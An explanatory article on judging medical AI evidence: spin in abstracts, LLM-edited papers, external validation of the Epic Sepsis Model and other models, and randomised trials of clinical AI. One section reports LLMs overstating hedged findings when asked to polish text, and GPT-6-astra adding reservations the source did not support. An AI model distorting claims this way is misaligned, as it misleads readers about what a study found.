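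SPIIN tested cancer trials, and a later experiment gives a reason for caution in applying its result to AI papers. For *The influence of the statistical significance of results and spin* (2022), Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke wrote four versions of an abstract comparing two invented drugs for back pain. The drugs always differed by 1.31 points, but the P value was 0.04 in two versions and 0.06 in the other two. One version in each pair had spin. Among the 297 health students and professionals who finished the questionnaire, spin swayed opinion only when the result was not significant. When it was significant, readers favoured the new drug with or without spin.

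Many AI papers report a favourable main result, so spin about the size of that result may add little to the impression it makes. A claim that the model is ready for use elsewhere could still change what a clinician does with the result, for example by making a test on old records look like grounds for buying the product. Neither experiment tested such a claim. Reading the results before the conclusion is an easy precaution, though neither experiment tested whether it helps. Spin may also matter to readers who rely on AI summaries, and Yun and colleagues studied whether it affects LLMs similarly.

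### How reliable are the counts of spin?

People who count spin have to judge tone. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on the subject, found that investigators also defined spin in various ways. This can be confusing, because all three AI reviews contain a figure of 56%, but each measures something different. Yuan and Tan's is for selective conclusions, Dhiman and colleagues' is for strong words anywhere in the paper, and the third is for recommending clinical use without external validation.

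Some counts include words that normally weaken a claim. Yuan and Tan report that 48% of abstracts contained qualifiers, such as "very" and "might", that made the findings seem stronger than they probably were. Counting "might" is reasonable when it suggests a benefit that the researchers never measured, as in "the model might save lives". But in "the model might be less accurate in other hospitals", it is a proper warning. A total that combines "might" with "very" therefore can't show how many abstracts overstate their results.

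The same problem affects Yuan and Tan's figure for selective conclusions. A conclusion has room for only one or two results, so leading with a significant main result is normal. Selectivity becomes spin when authors pass over a disappointing main result in favour of a better secondary one. Yuan and Tan also had one reviewer collect the data and consult a second only when unsure, so a confident mistake could have gone unchecked.

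Andaur Navarro and colleagues accept that any evaluation of spin will be partly subjective, and they warn against using their framework as a scoring tool. Even careful reviewers are sometimes inconsistent in ways that others might count against them. For example, Dhiman and colleagues state in their abstract that 27% of studies reported methods and results inconsistently, but their main text gives 15 of 62, or 24%, a discrepancy that is almost certainly a slip.

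People can judge tone fairly consistently, however. Two people labelled sentences to train the program used on the 1,200 abstracts, and they agreed on 94.5% of the sentences. Deciding whether a sentence is promotional is easier than deciding whether a study's methods justify it.

Comparing a paper's abstract with its discussion is easier than judging whether the abstract claims more than the study found. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an LLM rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections. In 2,955 articles from the journal *Healthcare*, the LLM rated the claim strongest in the abstract and weakest in the discussion. Thelwall used one LLM, took all the journals from one publisher and did not compare the ratings with human ones. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, since authors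 usually explain their reservations in the discussion.

Of the 21 abstracts that recommended using the model, 20 lacked external validation. This finding requires the least judgement of tone, because a reviewer only has to check whether the authors recommended the model and whether they tested it on outside data. The 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to almost 100%, so even the lowest plausible figure is high.

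### Do these cues still work when AI edits the papers?

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated that LLMs had helped with 89% of open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025. The estimate for abstracts alone was 68%.

They used 379 style words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common after ChatGPT arrived. They projected how often each word would have appeared without LLMs, based on papers published from 2018 to 2022. For example, they expected "these" in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but found it in 50%. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, LLMs must have edited at least 25% of abstracts to produce that gap (0.17 ÷ 0.67). They got the higher estimates by combining many words.

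The method depends on the projection, and it would count people who pick up an LLM's vocabulary from reading its output as users. But the estimates are close to the result of a mid-2025 survey, in which over 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing. The method works only on large collections. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that their earlier version can't identify individual abstracts that an LLM has processed.

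AI editing could make abstracts sound either more or less confident. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test that gave two models carefully hedged paragraphs containing invented data and asked them to make the text more polished and compelling for a top journal. The models strengthened the claims in all 45 cases, though one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, is now old. *SciZoom* (2026) found that in machine learning abstracts, hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% after LLMs arrived, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words barely changed. That drop is less than one word in an abstract of normal length, so no reader could notice it in a single paper. Hedging had also been declining in some scientific journals for decades before ChatGPT.

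Newer models can do the opposite and weaken claims. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When asked for a version that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. It also added many reservations that nothing in the paragraph supported. None of the models added such reservations when asked only to polish the paragraphs.

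A cautious or enthusiastic tone may therefore come from the authors' instructions to a chatbot. Relying too much on tone could also be unfair to authors who need help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that LLMs had helped with 72% of the 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% of those from mainly English-speaking countries.

Words such as "novel" and "remarkable" are now weaker evidence of how careful the researchers were, and "may" is weaker evidence of restraint. Claims that go beyond the study's design are still a useful cue, because editing the language doesn't change where the researchers tested the model or what they measured. An AI editor may remove some of these claims. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's retractions against the full papers and found that most corrected overstatements by the authors.

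## How well do published results hold up in other hospitals?

Models usually do somewhat worse in hospitals that didn't supply their training data. The drop in performance ranges from almost nothing to so much that the model is no longer useful. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good case study because several teams have tested it in many hospitals and its developer has answered the criticism and revised the model.

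### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems is a US company whose electronic record software stores data on more than 325 million patients. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

The first independent test appeared in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Researchers at the University of Michigan looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 18% of the cases.

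The drop in AUC is larger than it looks, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* therefore measures a loss as a share of the AUC above 0.5. By that measure, a model that falls from 0.76 to 0.63 loses half its discrimination (0.26 to 0.13), and one that falls from 0.83 to 0.63 loses about 60%.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis didn't account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also objected that the alert threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check more patients. The objection about the threshold is weak, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as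 many cases. The objection about tuning is stronger, because the study couldn't show how well a tuned model would have done.

Epic and the Michigan team had also measured different things. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given its definitions. The gap between 0.76 and 0.63 therefore reflects a harder prediction task as well as a new hospital.

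Later tests of the same version mostly agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 sets of results and got an AUC of 0.65. Two sets came from the University of Michigan and the other nine from a single hospital network, so the average reflects only two organizations. Within that network, the AUC ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others.

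### The revised version

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations still used the original, so papers on that version still matter to many clinicians.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

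The alerts were still a burden because, when the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

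Two other teams tested the new version in silent mode. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on their own health system's records and tested it on 198,494 later encounters there. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common sepsis definitions they used.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues also found lower AUCs for individual scores, but the drop was smaller (0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within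 12 hours).

The table gives the AUC per patient or hospital stay in each test.

| Test | Version | Setting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | Three sites | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Michigan study of 2021 | 1 | One university health system | 0.63 |
| Network results in Patel and colleagues | 1 | Nine hospitals | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | Four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
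| Wong and colleagues | 2 | The same four, with local tuning | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Nine hospitals, with local training | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Three hospitals, without local tuning | 0.86 |

The revised version did better than the original when Wong and colleagues tested both on the same patients. None of these teams compared tuned and untuned copies in the same hospital, so how much of the gain came from local tuning is unknown. The untuned copy near Boston did about as well as some of the tuned ones.

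An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the studies in Patel and colleagues' review covered first-generation models. That is fair, but it doesn't help a hospital that still uses one of those models. None of the tests in the table measured whether patients did better. Such evidence is rare for medical AI in general, and Lunde (2026) found it for only three of 1,357 cleared devices.

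### How much performance usually drops

The broadest review of image-reading AI, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Performance, mostly measured as AUC, fell for 70 of them (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). About 5% improved by 0.05 or more, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. None of the study characteristics the reviewers recorded predicted which algorithms would lose the most performance.

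Models for intensive care also tend to perform worse in other hospitals. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues found in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* that AUC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half the studies. A reader who sees only an internal AUC can therefore expect it to be a few hundredths lower elsewhere, and a drop of 0.10 would not be surprising.

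Results also depend on how strict the test is. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction* covered 91 studies of sepsis models. The median AUC was 0.886 when researchers tested models six hours before sepsis began, and 0.783 when they tested them on outside data at every time point in the stay, as a ward would use them. The review also reported a measure that rewards timely alerts and penalises false ones, on which a model that never raised an alert would score zero. The median score fell from 0.381 in internal tests to −0.164 in external ones.

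There is little sign that newer models perform better in other hospitals. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a review with data up to 2026, found that internal AUCs had risen slightly since 2019 while external AUCs had gradually declined. The review covers one narrow use and only 16 external validation sets, so the trend may not apply to other fields.

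All these averages may be too favourable, because they include only models that someone tested elsewhere and published. Most models never get that far.

### The COVID-19 models

During the pandemic, researchers produced hundreds of models within months. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues kept a running review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, from 2020 to 2022. In the last update, they rated 545 of 606 prognostic models at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk.

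*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) examined 62 studies of models that used chest X-rays or CT scans, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had used COVID-19 images from adults but taken images of other pneumonias from a public collection of images from children aged one to five. A model trained on such data can score well by distinguishing children from adults, which doesn't help in an adult clinic.

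### Why results change between hospitals

Published results most often fail to hold up in other hospitals because the patients differ. The University of Michigan reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, within the nine-hospital network, the old Epic model did worse where more patients had sepsis, several other illnesses or cancer. This is probably because very ill patients without sepsis resemble those who have it, which makes the two groups harder for the model to distinguish.

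Including many patients who are easy to classify raises a model's overall AUC. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Under one definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A doctor on a medical ward should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

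Patients can differ this much even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of the clinical variables studied were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap may be due to how many patients each service had, since statistical significance depends on sample size.

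Equipment, records and coding also vary between hospitals. ColonFlag, a model that looks for signs of bowel cancer in blood tests, uses a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size. A UK dataset lacked that measure, so the researchers removed it from the model before testing. The model still performed well (an AUC of 0.81), but *Clinical Prediction Models Incorporating Blood Test Trend for Cancer Detection* counts the validation as incomplete because the model had changed. Coding caused trouble for the first Epic model, which was trained on billing codes that hospitals use differently.

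Sometimes the original result was invalid because the same patients or images were in both the training and the test data. Roberts and colleagues describe public COVID-19 image collections assembled from older ones and released under new names. Developers could train on one collection, test on another that shared some of its images, and mistake this for an external test.

A perfect score is a warning sign that a model may not hold up in other hospitals. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* reviews models that predict low blood pressure after an anaesthetic. One had an AUC of 1.0 in 318 later patients, which the reviewers attributed to overfitting, data leakage or chance. The only model in the review that was tested at another site had an AUC of 0.654.

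A large drop in accuracy on new patients is hard to interpret. In *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model*, an image reader for capsule endoscopy (a swallowed camera that photographs the gut) was 98% accurate in internal tests but 85% on new cases. The drop could come from overlap between the training and internal test data, or from a different mix of patients in the new cases.

A model can also learn to recognise treatment instead of disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a model trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.94 in patients with a drain and 0.77 in patients without one, who still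 need the diagnosis.

The first Epic model had a similar weakness, because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. The new version may still have some of this problem. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But removing scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no such drop, so the lactate result may partly reflect which patients remained in the analysis.

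Finally, a model that once worked in a hospital can become less reliable there as care changes. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed who was in the wards and the model was raising spurious alerts. Slower changes, such as a new laboratory test or a new coding rule, can also make a model less reliable without anyone noticing.

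### Models that held up

Some models perform about as well in other hospitals as their developers reported. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' review, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported. Epic's published figure for another product did not hold up, so a developer's record with one product is a poor guide to the next.

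Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes Sepsis Watch's performance across health systems as strong but adds that such results are uncommon.

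Results from other fields are also mixed. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a brain-scan model had an external AUC of 0.957 on images from a different scanner. A handwriting model's accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages missing from its training data.

An external result that equals or beats the internal one still needs checking. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of AI for an eye cancer, describes a model whose AUC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 in outside patients. The reviewers suspect that the disease progressed at different rates in the two groups of patients. Yu and colleagues warn that better external results may come from data leakage or unrepresentative data.

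A model's discrimination can also hold up in other hospitals even when its calibration is poor. Most of the models in *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy* ranked patients adequately in outside data, but researchers had checked calibration for only a few, and those gave unreliable risks.

### Why one good external validation isn't enough

The old Epic model had an AUC of 0.72 at the two best hospitals in the nine-hospital network and 0.54, which is almost useless, at the worst. All nine hospitals belonged to the same organisation and ran the same model, so a study of only some of them could have reported a very different result depending on which it included.

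Some reviews give a prediction interval, which shows the spread across hospitals better than a confidence interval does. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* pooled eight external validations and found an average AUC of 0.830 (95% confidence interval 0.784 to 0.877), close to the internal average of 0.839. The prediction interval, which estimates where the AUC would fall in a new setting, was wider, at 0.64 to 0.97, so a hospital that adopted one of these models could get anything from a mediocre tool to an excellent one.

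Several validations in different kinds of hospitals are much more convincing than one, especially if the worst result is still acceptable. For a clinician, the most useful validation is one in a hospital like their own, even if its AUC is lower than the best published AUC.

### What an abstract can reveal

An abstract can't show that a model will work elsewhere, but it often contains enough to identify a likely problem.

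| Possible problem | What to look for in the abstract | What usually needs the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Number, type and location of hospitals; ward, emergency department or intensive care; share of patients with the outcome; exclusions | How the test patients differed from the training patients |
| Different equipment, records or coding | Whether the sites belong to one organisation; how the researchers defined the outcome | Makes of scanner; predictors missing at some sites |
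| Overlap between training and test data | Source of the test data, such as another hospital, a random split or a public collection | Whether the researchers removed duplicates and kept each patient in one set |
| Reliance on signs of treatment | When the model made its prediction; predictors such as drug or test orders | Results in patients not yet treated |
| Changes in care | First and last dates of the data; version of the model | Updates to the model during the study |

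The abstract of the 2021 Michigan study does well by this standard. It names one academic health system, gives the exact dates and explains how the researchers defined sepsis. A clinician at a small community hospital can see that the patients were probably sicker than their own. A reader today can also see that the data end in 2019. Epic released a new version three years later, but the reader has to learn that elsewhere because the abstract was published before the release.

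Exclusions are harder to spot. The key points at the top of Wong and colleagues' paper include the number of encounters, the range of AUCs and a warning about alerts, but don't mention that the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Many of those patients would be in the emergency department, so clinicians who work there have good reason to open the full paper.

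## What have randomised trials of medical AI shown?

Researchers have published well over a hundred randomised trials of medical AI. These trials can show whether patients do better when staff use an AI tool. Most report a favourable result, but usually for detection, time or ratings rather than patients' health.

### How the number of trials has grown

A 2022 review in *JAMA Network Open* found 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* found 86 trials of AI in clinical practice, and 70 of them (81%) had a positive result on the primary outcome. That outcome was mostly diagnostic yield or performance, so the 81% doesn't measure how often AI improved patients' health. It may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials. There were 417 papers on prospective trials of imaging AI in 2024 and 536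 in 2025, but not all prospective trials are randomised.

Trials of generative AI have multiplied faster. Ko and colleagues found two reports from 2023, eight from 2024, 39 from 2025 and 25 from roughly the first three months of 2026. Most trials were small, with a median of 100 participants, and 17 of the 74 reports used written cases or standardised scenarios. The most common use, in 33 reports, was giving medical information to patients or the public. Only 14 reports were about decision support.

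Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared results across tasks and concluded that AI helps clinicians find things on images but not make open-ended diagnoses. Large trials provide good support for the conclusion about images, but the one about diagnosis rests only on the trial in which GPT-4 didn't improve physicians' scores on written cases. Sánchez also chose the studies without a second reviewer and did not aim for a complete list.

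### MASAI: AI in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is one of the largest trials of medical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

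*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table adds detection rates and workload from an earlier MASAI paper, as given by Sánchez.

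| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | – |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, or a rate ratio of 1.20. Interval cancers were 0.88 times as frequent with AI-supported screening as with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

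The higher sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. The calculation treats only interval cancers as missed, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if no interval cancer is prevented. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, sensitivity would have risen to 78% (6.4 ÷ 8.16) even if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round might have found some of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez points out that none of the three main MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

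The best-supported conclusion is that this screening programme could cut its reading work by 44% without a large rise in interval cancers. That reduction matters a great deal for a programme short of radiologists, but less in countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to save.

Trials in colonoscopy have similar limits. In two trials that Sánchez describes, software that marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) helped doctors find them in more patients. The share of patients with at least one adenoma found rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second. In the first trial, most of the gain came from adenomas under 10 mm, which are less likely to become dangerous. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer.

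### Certified software that saved time but did not improve accuracy

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based diagnostic tool certified for medical use in the European Union since March 2025. The results are in a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the researchers randomised 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with either the tool or their usual resources. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

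The primary outcome, a physician's first-choice diagnosis being correct, occurred in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), both groups had started at about 23%, so looking things up helped, but the tool helped no more than other sources did. Physicians with the tool averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

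The trial doesn't rule out that the tool improves accuracy. Its 82 physicians had three cases each, so they gave at most 246 answers, and a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 14 percentage points worse to 10 points better. The trial also covered only three rare diseases.

In the GPT-4 trial, the model alone did far better than the physicians who used it. But Prof. Valmed alone was right in 33.3% of cases, the same as the physicians who used it, so following its advice more closely would not have helped them. Their confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. A doctor who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one, so the time saved could come with harms that this trial could not measure.

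### An LLM in Kenyan primary care

Few LLM trials have measured what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) did so at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomised 103 of them to use the clinics' electronic records with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check notes as the clinician writes them and raises an alert if something looks wrong.

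The primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This equates to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

The raw rates slightly favour the control group while the odds ratio favours the AI, probably because the odds ratio accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians. The largest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics with many patients in the AI group, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

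The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Each group had only about 100 failures, so the missing results could have changed the estimate.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher in the AI group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of almost the same tool in the same network, similarly found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors may not lead to fewer treatment failures if most patients recover anyway. Clinicians also often disregarded the tool. Reviewers of 1,000 serious alerts rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20%.

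### A chatbot that takes the history

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two Chinese hospitals where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA asks patients about their symptoms and history, then writes a report for the specialist. The final analysis covered 2,069 patients randomised to use PreA alone, with help from staff or not at all.

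The trial met all its primary outcomes. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients found communication easier, and specialists' ratings of care coordination rose from 1.73 to 3.69 out of 5.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds because specialists in the control group received a report that gave only the patient's age and sex. Almost any summary of the history would have been more useful. The shorter consultations are more convincing, although the patients had already spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. None of the primary outcomes measured whether patients got the right treatment or recovered sooner.

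### What to check in a trial abstract

The four trials differ in almost everything that determines what a clinician can conclude from them.

| | MASAI | ALLIANCE | AI Consult | PreA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was randomised | Women attending screening | Physicians | Clinical officers | Patients |
| Comparator | Two radiologists | Usual resources | Same records without AI | Report with age and sex only |
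| Primary outcome | Interval cancers | Correct first diagnosis | Treatment failure | Consultation time and ratings |
| Patient outcome? | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Sites | Swedish screening programme | Seven institutions, written cases | 16 clinics, one network | Two hospitals |
| Harms | Missed cancers, false alarms | Overconfidence | Hospital admissions, deaths | None in the abstract |

Trials of decision support often randomise clinicians or whole clinics instead of individual patients, because clinicians may apply what they learn from an alert to patients in the control group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians provide less information than 9,691 patients randomised individually. The abstract should give the numbers of both patients and clinicians. Some results in a trial paper may not come from the randomised comparison.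 For example, Tao and colleagues report that specialists in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than specialists who weren't taking part.

The control group should receive the care that patients or clinicians would otherwise get. A weak comparator makes a tool look better, and one unlike local care makes the result hard to apply there.

An abstract's conclusion should start from the primary outcome, as Agweyu and colleagues' does. The University of Birmingham's press release on that trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, instead puts a secondary result in the headline and mentions below it that patient outcomes did not differ significantly. News of the time saved in ALLIANCE also rests on a secondary outcome. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, a copy of the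 trial's registry entry, gives better diagnosis as the aim.

A paper can legitimately report a secondary outcome. ScreenTrustMRI randomised women with a clear mammogram but a high AI score to MRI or no MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports the cancers that MRI found and states in its abstract that the primary outcome, advanced cancer within 27 months, will follow. A clinician can save such a paper and wait for the main result.

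The result of a trial at a single hospital may depend on one enthusiastic department. Even sixteen clinics, if they share an owner and a record system, are in some ways more like one site than sixteen.

**Harms.** Agweyu and colleagues call the tool "safe" in the abstract of the Kenyan trial, but explain in the discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms. If none of *n* patients had a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool among about 4,700 patients, so the true rate could be up to about 1 in 1,600, and a busy clinic network would reach that many visits quickly.

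### How many cleared devices have been tested in trials

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials linked to every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had registered prospective trials, 12 had results in a peer-reviewed journal and three had a trial whose primary outcome mattered directly to patients. In radiology, only three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

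Even the 34 trials are weaker evidence than readers might expect from trials. Many were observational, and the researchers classed four as retrospective in their table. In 28 of the 34, the primary outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure.

Few devices have trials because most don't need one to reach the market. Nearly all go through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez says that due diligence begins with clearance.

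The search probably missed some trials. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices, so they could easily miss a trial that began after clearance or that the company did not mention. They could not open every summary, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Their PubMed search relied on product and company names, which many papers leave out of the abstract.

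For example, the search seems to have missed MASAI, a trial of more than 100,000 women. MASAI is listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* identifies its software as a version of Transpara, a product with FDA clearance. But MASAI ran solely in one country outside the US, and none of the 34 trials in the table did.

The figure of three is therefore unreliable, but the finding that most of the devices have no randomised trial is sound. Even if the search found only one trial in ten, three-quarters of the devices would still have none. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a different method and also found few trials. It examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, and only six of them reported a randomised trial. Neither count compares AI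 devices with other medical devices, so they don't show that AI devices are less likely to have a randomised trial.

Clinicians can also use this work to check a particular product, because Abulibdeh and colleagues published the full list of devices with the trial numbers they found. Evidence may exist even if a device's entry is blank, so the clinician should ask the company for it.

### Does every tool need a trial?

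The main objection to requiring trials is that software changes faster than researchers can test it. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported its primary outcome in 2026. By then, a newer version of Transpara was available that gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. The Kenyan trial was fast, taking just over a year from its first patient to publication. But when Michigan Public (2026) reported on GPT-4o in July 2026, OpenAI had already replaced it with newer models.

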